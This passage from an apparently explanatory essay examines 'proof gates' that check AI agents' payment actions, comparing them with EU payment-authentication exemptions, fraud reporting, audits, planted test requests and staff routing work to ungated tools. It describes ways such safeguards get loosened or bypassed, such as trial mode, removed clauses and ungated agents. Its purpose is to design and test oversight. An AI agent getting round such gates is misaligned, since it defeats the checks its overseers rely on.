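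A proof gate could use the same principle. The operator would decide in advance which result ends an exemption, so the safety team wouldn't have to win an argument with the sales team each time. The European rule is not especially strict, though. A provider can keep using the exemption for six months while its fraud rate is too high, and it needs only three months at an acceptable rate to get the exemption back.

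The formula can also hide a dangerous exemption. Suppose a provider handles 100 million euros of payments and exempts 20 million euros of them. If fraud is 0.2 percent on the exempt payments and 0.01 percent on the rest, total fraud is 48,000 euros, or 0.048 percent. Under a limit of 0.06 percent, the provider could keep the exemption even though fraud is 20 times as common on exempt payments. However, the rules require providers to record fraud separately for each exemption, so a regulator who asks for the figures can notice this.

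Payment fraud is common enough to measure every quarter, but serious accidents with AI agents may be too rare for such a test. An operator could instead look for an earlier warning sign, for example by having a prover check each day's payments to an exempt customer overnight, when nobody is waiting for the result. If the prover found a payment that broke a clause, the exemption would end the next morning. This would catch only violations of the written specification, and some searches would still time out.

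### Publishing coverage

Outsiders can object to a shrinking requirement only if they know about it. The EU's payment rules make providers record, at least quarterly, how many payments used each exemption. Providers must show these figures to regulators on request, and the authorities publish totals.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that payment providers used strong authentication for about 77 percent of credit transfers by value. In 2024 they used it for only 40 percent of card payments by number, largely because customers often make small contactless payments without it.

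The fraud figures are some evidence that the requirement works, but they are hard to interpret. Card fraud was about 17 times as common as in domestic payments when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be mandatory. Those payments differ from domestic ones in other ways, so the missing check may explain only part of the gap. For credit transfers, fraud was more common with strong authentication than without it. The EBA and ECB think this is probably because providers use the check for riskier or larger payments.

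A proof gate could produce the same misleading result. If a company requires proofs only for dangerous actions, gated actions may cause more accidents than exempt ones, and someone could wrongly conclude that the gate is useless. The company would have to compare similar actions with and without the gate to find out whether it prevents accidents.

Published figures can also show which exemptions deserve attention. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports very low fraud for special corporate payment systems in every country. Fraud was higher in some cases where customers had listed the recipient as a trusted beneficiary or were supposedly paying themselves. The invented payment company's exemption for an important customer carries the same risk.

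These totals don't show how often a provider has lost the low-risk exemption, so we can't use them to judge how well the automatic withdrawal works. High coverage also doesn't protect against every attack. EBA (2025) says that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that criminals increasingly manipulate customers into making the payment themselves. Such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. Similarly, an attacker who can't get past a proof gate might send a false invoice that satisfies every clause.

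### Who controls the gate and who checks the figures

The person who can loosen the proof requirement should not have a sales target that the requirement makes harder to reach. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this separation, along with rewarding careful review and removing targets based on output volume. At the payment company, the payments team could ask for an exemption, but someone whose pay didn't depend on the number of payments would decide.

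That person might be blamed for an accident but would not suffer from the delays, so they could refuse sensible corrections as well as dangerous ones. The company could make them responsible for reducing false refusals too, and give them the budget to improve the prover and update the world model.

An outside auditor can check whether a company's figures are right. Under the EU's payment rules, an audit must confirm that a provider's fraud rates are complete and accurate. The European Commission argues, in a memorandum reproduced on the Italian legal site Diritto Bancario, that a statutory auditor should examine the provider's fraud monitoring because the exemption depends on it. Providers have a reason to report a low rate, especially as customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.

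Besides reading the written policy, an auditor of a proof gate would have to compare the current specification with the original, check whether the gate was blocking actions, and look in the bank's records for payments that never passed through it. An annual audit could still miss a gate that spent most of the year in trial mode and returned to normal a week before the auditor arrived. A tamper-resistant log of every change would make that harder to hide.

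### Planting unsafe requests

A company can test its safeguards by sending them requests they should block. Many airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds a fake image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test.

Planted requests could test both the software and the people at a proof gate. A payment that clearly breaks a clause should always fail. If it goes through, someone may have removed the clause, put the gate in trial mode or left a route around it. If the gate refuses the payment and passes it to an employee, the test shows whether that person overrides the refusal. The company has to make sure the payment can't actually run, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands among the approval prompts in its experiment.

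Tests can also give staff a better reason to pay attention. In the earlier example, only 2 of the 290 requests refused because of timeouts were unsafe, so staff should uphold one refusal in 145. If the company adds 15 planted requests, staff should uphold 17 of 305 refusals, or about one in 18, and anyone who approves everything will soon make a mistake the company can see.

Even a good result is reliable only if it comes from a fair number of tests. If a team correctly refuses 60 independent planted requests, its true error rate could be as high as 5 percent, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier. Staff may also learn to recognise the tests, perhaps because the same invented supplier appears in all of them, and then handle only those requests carefully.

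Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that people may try to improve the measurement rather than their decisions. They also propose letting people review related actions together. If one change in a supplier's fees causes 40 refusals, staff could then answer one question about the fee instead of handling 40 payments separately.

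### When people avoid the gate

All of these controls can fail if people do their work outside the gated system. An employee who can't get an exemption may use another AI agent that has no gate, or make the payment directly on the bank's website. The company's figures would still look good, because they would include only the work that went through the gate.

Suppose a strict gate stops every unsafe action that reaches it, but 30 percent of the work moves to ungated tools. If unsafe actions are equally common in gated and ungated work, the gate stops 70 percent of them. If a looser gate stops 90 percent of the unsafe actions that reach it and only 5 percent of the work moves away, it stops 85.5 percent overall. The strict gate stops more than the looser one only if less than 14.5 percent of the work moves away from it.

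Many users of coding agents switched off the safeguards that interrupted them, which is some reason to take this objection seriously. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too much on AI. But the users of coding agents were mostly free to change their own settings, and a company can prevent that.

A company can also make the ungated tools less useful. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the Airlock holds the payment credentials, and the payment provider accepts instructions only from it. An employee can open another agent, but that agent cannot make payments. This works well for money and database access, but less well for information the employee has already seen, since they can copy it into any program.

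The other approach is to require fewer proofs and make them easier to produce. The hard stops in the Partners clinics suggest that people can accept a strict rule for years if it seldom interrupts their work.

Choosing a narrower proof requirement at the start differs from loosening a broader one later, because the operator makes the choice openly and can compare the protection it gives up with the friction it avoids. At the invented payment company, a threshold of 5,000 euros would cover 74 percent of the value if it lasted, compared with the 23 percent left after three changes to the original rule. But the company could still raise the threshold to 10,000 euros later, so the narrower rule would also need expiry dates, audits and published coverage.

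Researchers have tried only a few of these measures on AI agents. He et al. tested verified plans in simulations, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among approval prompts, and OpenAI has only recently introduced blocking by default in Control Room. No one seems to have tested a proof gate for agents with capability modules, expiring or self-tightening exemptions, published coverage, independent gate owners or outside audits.

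A large company could test expiry dates fairly cheaply by choosing half of its new exemptions at random, giving them a 90-day limit and leaving the others open-ended. A year later, it could compare how many exemptions in each group were still active, how much money had bypassed the gate because of them and how much work had moved to tools without a gate.
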